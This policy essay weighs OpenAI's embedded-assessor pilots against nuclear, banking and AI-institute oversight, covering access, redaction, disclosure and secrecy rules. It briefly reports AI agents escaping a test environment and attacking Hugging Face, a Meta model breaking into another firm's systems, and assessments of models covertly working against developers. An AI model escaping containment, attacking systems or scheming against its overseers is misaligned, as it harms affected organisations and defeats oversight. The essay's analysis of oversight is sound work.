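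In his blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite any. But he pointed out that OpenAI had presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and hadn't mentioned Altman's pledge. He took that as a sign that the company was backing away from the pledge.

### The four agreements

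The assessors have different jobs, so their access differs too.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which its researchers analyse on Goodfire's own platform |
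| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, many old transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments |

Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI defined the subject of METR's first assessment, a single training run, but not its length in weeks. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns as its collaboration progresses, so the arrangement seems open-ended.

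OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest concerns. Any company would want to screen outsiders who will read its models' private reasoning. But a lab could also use the screening to keep out someone whose conclusions it expects to dislike, and could easily cite confidentiality as the reason.

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which provides computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. METR takes no money from labs, while Apollo generally asks them to pay the market rate.

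Of the four assessors, Goodfire is the least independent of OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, and Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but outsiders should probably treat that work as help with OpenAI's research and look to the other three for an independent opinion.

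Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes disagreements first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. This lets Transluce bypass a hostile manager, although the committee is still part of the organisation under assessment.

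### Redactions and unreleased models

OpenAI has a redaction right over Transluce's report, which lets it see the report before publication and ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so a lab could stretch that phrase to cover most of a report. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo's terms are narrower in that OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

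METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, followed a different procedure. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A fact therefore stayed secret until the company agreed to release it. Apollo and Transluce can put a fact in their drafts, and OpenAI has to object to keep it out, knowing that they may tell readers that something important is missing. That should discourage petty objections but may not discourage serious ones, since Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence in METR's November report and let METR disclose that it had done so.

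The rule for unreleased models is stricter. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about such models. In the lunch example, the researcher's finding was most worrying because the effect was stronger in the newer model. A Transluce assessor who made the same discovery could publish the result for the older model but would have to leave out the comparison. OpenAI has an obvious reason for the rule, since competitors could also learn from the comparison that it has a stronger model. But OpenAI uses internal models for its own work, and they may cause harm long before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running an internal test.

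The Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management will know about the newer model, but other labs and the public won't. Transluce's summary of the terms leaves unclear whether Transluce could publish its old results once OpenAI releases the model.

### From a corridor to a public report

Apollo also can't publish information based on what OpenAI's employees tell it unless Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that the information is correct. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

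Suppose an Apollo assessor is waiting for the coffee machine at OpenAI when an engineer mentions that his team stopped reading one category of safety warnings in the spring because there were too many. The assessor thinks the public should know, but faces several obstacles to including the remark in a published report.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees approved to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before the two discuss anything of substance. An engineer who learns this may well decide that the warnings aren't worth the trouble, particularly so soon after the dismissals, and end the conversation there.

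If he has already told her, she still can't publish it on his word. She can look for evidence in the monitoring records, which are part of Apollo's agreed access. They may show that nobody opened those warnings after April, which would establish the gap independently. They probably won't show why the team stopped or whether a manager approved. To find that out, she may need messages or minutes outside her access, which OpenAI can refuse to provide.

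She can also ask OpenAI to attest to the story, and the company may confirm it, correct it or decline. But if only five people knew about the decision, her request could help OpenAI identify the engineer. She may therefore choose not to ask, in which case Apollo has no refusal to report and readers won't learn that there was anything to ask about. Whistleblower laws that protect reports to an authority wouldn't necessarily help the engineer either, because an assessor from a nonprofit isn't an authority.

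If the assessor gets her evidence, OpenAI can ask for redactions. It might want to remove the number of warnings and what they covered, arguing that an attacker could use the details. The published version might then contain only the finding that OpenAI failed to review some warnings for a time, with a note that the supporting evidence is missing. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible if outsiders could exploit the gap, but another lab with the same backlog of warnings would also have to wait to learn of the problem.

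There are decent reasons for an attestation rule. The engineer might be wrong, out of date, or annoyed with his manager. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may tell an onsite reviewer things informally that they haven't raised with management, which makes these conversations valuable but hard for a company to anticipate. A statement the company has formally confirmed is also better evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company can't later dismiss it as one person's opinion. Employees' own words can still pass this kind of screening. METR's Frontier Risk Report quotes an Anthropic employee on the main way the company discourages models from cheating in training.

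Apollo's right to disclose refusals gives the rule some balance. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm 20 true statements, ten of which would embarrass the company. If OpenAI declines eight of the embarrassing statements and two of the harmless ones, eight of its ten refusals concern something embarrassing, and readers should suspect that any given refusal does. OpenAI could hide the pattern by declining eight of the harmless statements too, but Apollo could then report 16 refusals out of 20. OpenAI would probably do best to confirm whatever it can. The right to disclose refusals helps only if Apollo makes the requests and can describe the refusals clearly enough for readers to judge them.

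### Approved contacts and no Slack

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said employees help assessors by telling them what they are missing. She also complained that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's internal Slack, and said nobody would call someone an employee if they had no Slack access and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

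Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had fired, agreed. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He thinks embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees and aren't just hired for a specific job.

The critics are right that an assessor limited to approved contacts and set documents tends to get answers only to questions she already knows how to ask. If she could read a team's Slack, she might discover that engineers had been joking for months about a safeguard nobody trusted, which a safety document written for her would be unlikely to mention.

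A lab's Slack contains release plans, customers' problems and discussion of new model designs. An assessor doesn't need most of this, and she would still know it when she visited the next lab. OpenAI could reasonably keep her out of the company-wide system and still let her read the channels of the teams she is assessing. Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels, interviews and meetings among the things assessors could have access to.

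OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

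The reply is fair about industry practice, since only a handful of these assessments had ever taken place. It is less convincing as a reason for the particular limits OpenAI chose, because the company already had detailed proposals to work from and some experience of wider access. In July, it had let two outsiders read its code and interview about a dozen people. OpenAI's promise to go further will be fairly easy to check, because the company and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 that has "broader and deeper" access. They have yet to settle the details.

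### How the terms compare with outside proposals

Charnock and colleagues published their paper eight weeks before OpenAI announced its programme. They set out seven questions that a lab and its assessors need to answer and recommended an answer to each.

| Question | Recommendation | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and alignment | Mainly alignment, with some work on monitoring |
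| How do they get information? | With the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work | Through selected systems and documents, and in some cases approved staff |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| When do they come? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | At times agreed with OpenAI |
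| What are the terms? | The lab grants every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it shares | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests |
| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months | Two reports from Apollo and one from Transluce, which can't cover internal-only models |
| Who hears about serious disputes? | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | Executives and a board committee, under Transluce's terms |

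Surprisingly, none of the four assessors focuses mainly on the security controls on internal agents, even though OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that labs may be reluctant to show outsiders these controls, because the details would help an attacker. They also knew of no assessment that had tried to examine them.

A lab changes its models, tools and permissions constantly, so what assessors find on a short visit in December may no longer be true in March. A team that knows when the assessors are coming can also tidy up first. Charnock and colleagues mention unannounced assessments as an option but recommend continuous presence, which makes surprise visits unnecessary.

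The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare what different labs allowed. This disclosure makes it harder for a lab to claim it gave employee-like access when it only provided selected documents for six weeks, though it doesn't strengthen a weak agreement.

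### What assessors take with them

Redaction rights let a lab control what assessors publish, but the lab also has to worry about what they remember and overhear. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could work only on the lab's own devices and that a lawyer could check their notes before they leave the building. The lab could also log what they open and seat them away from teams uninvolved in the assessment.

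Seating involves this trade-off. If the 20-metre limit in the coworking hub also applies in labs, giving assessors a room at the far end of the building will probably prevent many leaks about the lab's next model, but also casual conversations with staff at the coffee machine.

Because assessors remember what they learn inside a lab, a cooling-off period bars them from joining a competitor for a set time. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an assessor might pose less risk to a lab's secrets than its own employees, who may be able to go straight to a rival. California's ban on non-compete clauses is one reason employees can do that, and it might also make a cooling-off period hard to enforce against an individual assessor there. A lab would face less legal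 risk if it instead stopped inviting organisations that ignored the cooling-off period.

A ban on taking a job with a competitor wouldn't by itself stop an assessor from staying with her current employer and assessing the competitor next. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and both want it to return. It could send different people to each company, but separate teams can't compare what they find.

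Assessors' notes also create a legal risk. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and Charnock and colleagues warn that courts could order the same for assessors' records. After the antitrust suit of September 2026, a lab's lawyers will presumably consider what a plaintiff could find in the notebook of someone who had worked at two of the defendants. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors promise to warn the lab of any demand for their records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

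The paper also suggests exit clauses, which seem much less wise. They would let a lab withdraw from an assessment before the assessors publish. This might persuade a nervous lab to take part, but the lab would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were worst. If a lab insists on an exit clause, the assessor should at least be free to announce that the lab has used it.

Labs that volunteer also take a risk that others avoid, because an assessor may find something embarrassing at OpenAI while a company that has never admitted an assessor keeps a clean record. Charnock and colleagues fear that this could discourage labs from taking part or lead them to offer less access. Illinois has begun to reduce the difference with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But a compliance audit is narrower than an embedded assessment and may not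 require anyone to work in the company's offices.

### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic's promise goes further than OpenAI's pilots in at least one way, because Amodei committed the company to an ongoing arrangement. A permanent team could return to a question months later and check whether the company had made the fixes it promised. Anthropic has also announced that a METR team will get employee-like access.

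The published results so far are mostly reviews of Anthropic's own documents. This autumn, METR reviewed two sections of the company's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Anthropic clearly gave METR a lot of private evidence for the automated research review, since the company later redacted so much of it. But an evaluator can do this work from its own office, so the reviews don't show whether the permanent arrangement has begun or whether METR's staff at Anthropic will be free to talk to anyone they like.

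There is less to examine at other labs. By September, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had expressed general support for embedded assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues. This doesn't commit either company to a date, an assessor or a rule about what employees can say. NPR reported in August that one of Meta's models got onto the internet during a security test and broke into another company's systems, which gives Meta particular reason to consider embedded assessments.

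## What changes when government staff share the premises?

The assessors OpenAI admitted in November can embarrass the company but can't punish it. Suppose an engineer in the shared workspace instead tells a regulator's employee that his team stopped reading a category of safety warnings. Her agency can demand the records without waiting for OpenAI to confirm his story, and can perhaps fine the company for what they show. An engineer who knows this may keep quiet, but one who has spent months trying to get his managers to listen may welcome the chance to tell her.

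American nuclear plants and large banks have had officials on site for decades, and their experience shows how this can go well or badly.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's December 2022 background paper, *Resident Inspector Program*, reports about 150 of these "resident inspectors". The inspectors watch operators at work, read their logs and hear safety concerns from plant employees.

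A federal regulation, NRC's *Inspections* (2014), requires each nuclear plant to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them. Inspectors must also have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have met the rules on identification, security and radiation. Altman promised outside evaluators similar access, but a nuclear plant can't scale back the access it must give. Plant staff also may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

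NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Between them, inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern. They record only problems above a minimum level of significance. The plant deals with minor ones itself, and inspectors aren't allowed to keep a tally of them. A technician who mentions a trivial fault is therefore unlikely to start a formal case, which probably makes it easier for people to talk to the inspector.

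The NRC has always worried that resident inspectors would grow too friendly with plant staff. It first planned to move them at least every five years. GAO, Congress's auditor, warned in *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* that each move would cost an inspector $7,700 on average and that many might resign. The limit later became seven years, and this summer it rose to ten. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) records the same change for inspectors at fuel plants. The NRC probably extended the limit partly to help recruitment, since a working group had already been looking for ways to attract and keep residents. An inspector can normally return to a reactor site only after at least four years elsewhere.

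Resident inspectors also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and their managers assess their objectivity in writing every year. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector can also fail by becoming hostile. Managers ask the company running the plant for its opinion of the inspectors. This may expose a bully, but it also lets the company complain about an inspector who is merely strict.

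NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025) sets rules for how inspectors socialise with plant staff. An inspector may eat in the plant's cafeteria at the normal price and may join an informal coffee club. She shouldn't go to a party or picnic that is essentially for the plant's staff unless she is there officially. She has to consult her managers about a friendship with an employee, but she can meet the same person at church or at her children's football match.

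These rules would allow an inspector to have coffee in an AI hub, but she might have to pay for lunch even if it is free for everyone else. The rules would be harder to apply to the friendships that hubs are meant to encourage. The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker because an inspector in an AI lab would have fewer agreed standards to apply and would learn things that competitors badly want to know. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant checks a licensed design against detailed requirements, and what she learns is seldom worth much to another plant.

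### Examiners in large banks

Bank examiners handle more commercially valuable information. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each large, complex firm it supervises. After reforms that began in 2011, teams for the most important firms had 12 to 40 people, according to a New York Fed statement (2014). By law, the firms must provide any information the New York Fed requests.

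In return, the law keeps most examination results secret. A bank can't publish its own supervisory rating, and American public-records law specifically exempts bank examinations. Secrecy lets bankers discuss a weakness without frightening depositors, but it also stops the public from seeing whether the examiners did anything about it.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong. Beim (2014) later told the Senate that Dudley had asked for a study of systemic risk. For his report, Beim interviewed New York Fed staff, many of whom thought supervisors showed "excessive deference" to banks. One said he had seen "capture" set in within three weeks. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Some examiners believed they had to avoid confrontation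 to get information, although the law already entitled them to it. Staff were also reluctant to contradict their bosses.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of a group of new expert examiners and worked on Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, by the news organisation ProPublica, her supervisor tried to get her to change this finding, and the Fed fired her a week later, after seven months in the job.

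She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of them public in September 2014. In one recording, examiners had just questioned Goldman about a deal that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady. A colleague worried that the questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The staff in that conversation talked as if they depended on Goldman's goodwill, even though their institution could compel it to answer.

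The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said that Segarra had no experience as an examiner, that senior colleagues had taken her concerns seriously, and that it had fired her only for her performance. It also pointed out that she had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint. Dudley told the Senate that a committee had "fully vetted" her finding before overruling it, as Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman* reported. The courts dismissed her lawsuit because the whistleblower law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, so they never decided why she was fired.

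Segarra chose what to record, and the tapes concern one team at one bank. Beim's findings are stronger evidence because they came from many employees and the New York Fed itself commissioned the work. The tapes mainly suggest that some of the old habits survived the 2011 reforms. The New York Fed said that the confidentiality of supervision limited how fully it could answer Segarra, so outsiders can't settle this dispute, just as they can't settle the one over OpenAI's dismissals.

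### Does being close to a bank improve supervision?

Beim's interviews suggest that examiners can get too close to the firms they examine. Economists have studied closures of regulators' local offices to test whether examiners can also be too far away.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024), in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, studied closures between 2002 and 2013. Three federal agencies supervise American banks, so different offices can supervise two banks in the same county. When one office closes, a more distant one takes over its banks, while neighbouring banks keep the same office. Both groups face the same local economy, so a difference that appears after the closure is probably due to the change in supervision. The agencies also seem to have closed offices because workloads fell elsewhere in the region, not because the local banks were in trouble.

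Banks that lost their nearby office increased lending by 6–10%, mostly in riskier categories. Their overall risk-taking rose by 19–32% of the sample average. They set aside less money for bad loans and were more likely to fail in the 2008–09 crisis. The effects were larger where the new office was further away.

*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) found the same pattern at one of the three agencies between 1985 and 2015. After an office closed, banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by roughly 2–4%, so a bank with a ratio of 8% would have ended up at about 7.8%. Banks also paid 10% more in dividends. The number failing each quarter rose by three to five per 10,000, mostly two or three years after the closure, though this result was only just statistically significant. New offices had the opposite effect on capital, and state-chartered banks in the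 same places, which had a different supervisor, didn't change.

In a more extreme case, the office that supervised savings banks across several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 for political reasons, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision department refused to go. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) found that these institutions took on much more risk than similar ones elsewhere. This shows the value of having enough examiners more than the value of having them nearby. It also supports the auditors' old warning to the NRC about the risks of making experienced staff move.

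Other research finds that local ties make supervisors lenient. In a 2014 study that Lim and colleagues cite, Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal examiners, who take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. The state examiners' leniency seemed to come mainly from concern about the local economy, and the researchers found no sign that the examiners were hoping for industry jobs.

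On balance, distance did more harm than closeness in these studies. But Lim and colleagues chose community banks, whose examiners travel to them from a nearby office. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a team that sits inside Goldman for years, and the evidence of deference comes from that setting. They support an institute with an office near the labs and frequent visits more clearly than one with a permanent desk inside a lab.

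### What the safety institutes have agreed with labs

Safety institutes have no such powers and rely on agreements. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They provided for joint research and for access to major new models before and after release. Neither the government nor the companies published the full terms when they announced the agreements.

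UK AISI describes itself as "not a regulator" and says that companies remain responsible for the safety of their models. It publishes selected results and withholds commercially sensitive details. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI for joint research, including work on monitoring how models reason. Such a partnership lets government researchers see unfinished work, which they wouldn't see if they only tested a model shortly before release.

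A lab that shares information with either the US or the UK AI Safety Institute may in effect be sharing it with both. In late 2024 the institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The companies didn't have to go through the process twice, but a second government learned about their models.

In November 2023, leading labs agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the British institute that access. The agreement was voluntary, so the labs had broken no law, and the institute could do little except keep asking. Access has improved considerably since then, but the labs still decide how much to offer.

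### When an official takes notes

An official's notes can also reach people who were never in the building. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a competitor or journalist, can ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. If the visitor at the invented lunch works for CAISI and emails her manager about the model that can work alone for a week, the email is probably an agency record.

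The agency could still refuse to release it. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information is confidential if a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Test results that a lab sends to CAISI under a written agreement fit that description well. The lunch remark is a weaker case because nobody gave an assurance and the researcher made it in front of a rival. The Court left open whether an assurance is always necessary, so her employer could argue that the remark is exempt but might not succeed.

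AI labs could get firmer protection from a formal cooperative research agreement with a federal laboratory, which lets the agency withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. But AI companies have no equivalent of the public-records exemption for bank examinations, so officials may have to justify each refusal to release records case by case.

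British law is similar. UK AISI is part of a government department, and the public can request its recorded information. Information that a company supplied in confidence is exempt, while other commercially sensitive material is exempt only if the public interest favours secrecy. The law doesn't oblige an official to write down what she remembers. This gives her a reason not to take notes, even though notes might help settle a dispute like the one at OpenAI.

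### People who change employers

Officials remember what they hear, and many of them move between government and the labs. Wang left UK AISI for OpenAI, and Wallich left it for Constellation. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American institute, had run a research team at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

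An institute could hardly test frontier models without hiring people who have built them. But this hiring also gives lab staff a reason to be careful, because the official they are talking to may work for a competitor next year. The official may also soften her questions if she hopes to work for the company she is testing. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that this second worry is easy to exaggerate, at least in banking.

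Banking also has an example of information reaching someone after he changed jobs. Rohit Bansal left the New York Fed and joined Goldman Sachs in 2014. A former colleague still at the New York Fed passed him confidential documents about a bank that Goldman was advising. Both men pleaded guilty to a crime, and Goldman paid more than $80 million in penalties to state and federal regulators. A ban on Bansal taking the job might have prevented the leak, but the leak also depended on a friendship the two men had properly formed in a shared office.

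US law requires senior bank examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. No similar rule applies specifically to staff at AI institutes. General ethics law does require a federal official to withdraw from decisions about a company once she starts discussing a job there. But she can still take what she already knows to the new job, and her knowledge of a test she finished last month may be the most valuable part of it.

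The same problem is worse with secondments, in which one organisation lends an employee to another, because everyone expects the employee to return. The main American scheme lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits but not from companies, so CAISI could use it to borrow an academic but not an Anthropic engineer. Engineers at SEMATECH took what they learned back to their employers, which was the purpose of the consortium. A lab that lent someone to a government tester would have to promise that the person would not bring back what they learned, and its rivals would have to believe that promise.

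### The European Commission

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had enforcement powers under the AI Act over companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including to source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

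The Commission must protect trade secrets that it obtains this way. The Act's chapter on enforcement against these models does not explicitly allow it to station an inspector in a lab or arrive unannounced, so the Commission has less physical access than the NRC. Congress and the NRC designed their system for fixed sites under American jurisdiction, but most of the labs' staff and computers are outside the EU.

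The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. A nonprofit researcher with a desk in a hub might advise a lab one month and gather evidence for a regulator the next, and the colleagues she eats lunch with would have no way to know unless she told them.

None of the officials known to use the hubs works for an enforcement body, but the hubs don't identify all their government visitors, so a lab researcher who wants to know whether an official can start an investigation has to ask the official.

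### Should advisers be separate from enforcers?

The best argument for keeping government staff and researchers apart comes from aviation. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend pilots' licences, invited pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots didn't trust it, so the following year NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it passes on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so pilots know in advance what they can't safely report.

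An AI institute could work in a similar way, and lab staff would probably tell it things they would hide from the Commission. It would be harder to conceal the source, however, because thousands of pilots might have misread an instrument, but perhaps only three labs have a model that can work alone for a week.

Those who want a single body with powers can cite Politico's report and Peach Bottom, where the industry's own inspectors complained for years before the regulator closed the plant. An adviser hears only what a company chooses to tell it, and a company with something to hide will be selective. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting outside assessors take unresolved concerns to a government body. This would connect the two roles, but it would also give engineers some of the same reasons to stay silent that they have with a regulator.

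Suppose a lab's staff know of 100 safety problems. They tell an adviser about 60, and the lab fixes half of those, or 30. They tell a regulator about only 30, but the regulator gets 90% of them fixed, or 27. If the regulator can find another 20 problems by demanding documents, it gets 45 fixed, 15 more than the adviser. These numbers are invented, but they show that which role gets more problems fixed depends heavily on whether written records reveal the problems staff won't mention. Records often do reveal them in nuclear power, but in AI much of the information may exist only in researchers' heads or in a chat channel that nobody thinks to request.

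The New York Fed's experience suggests that legal powers alone are not enough, since its examiners had them and were still afraid of upsetting Goldman. For shared workspaces, it seems better to put advisers and regulators in separate bodies, provided that the regulator works elsewhere and can compel the labs to answer. The labs are then candid with the adviser, and they know that if they refuse to cooperate with her, they may have to deal with the regulator instead.

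The separation has to last, though. In November 2024 the British government said it planned to make the labs' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent statutory body. It has not yet done so, but a researcher who speaks freely to an adviser today can't be sure what powers the adviser's employer will have when someone later rereads the notes.
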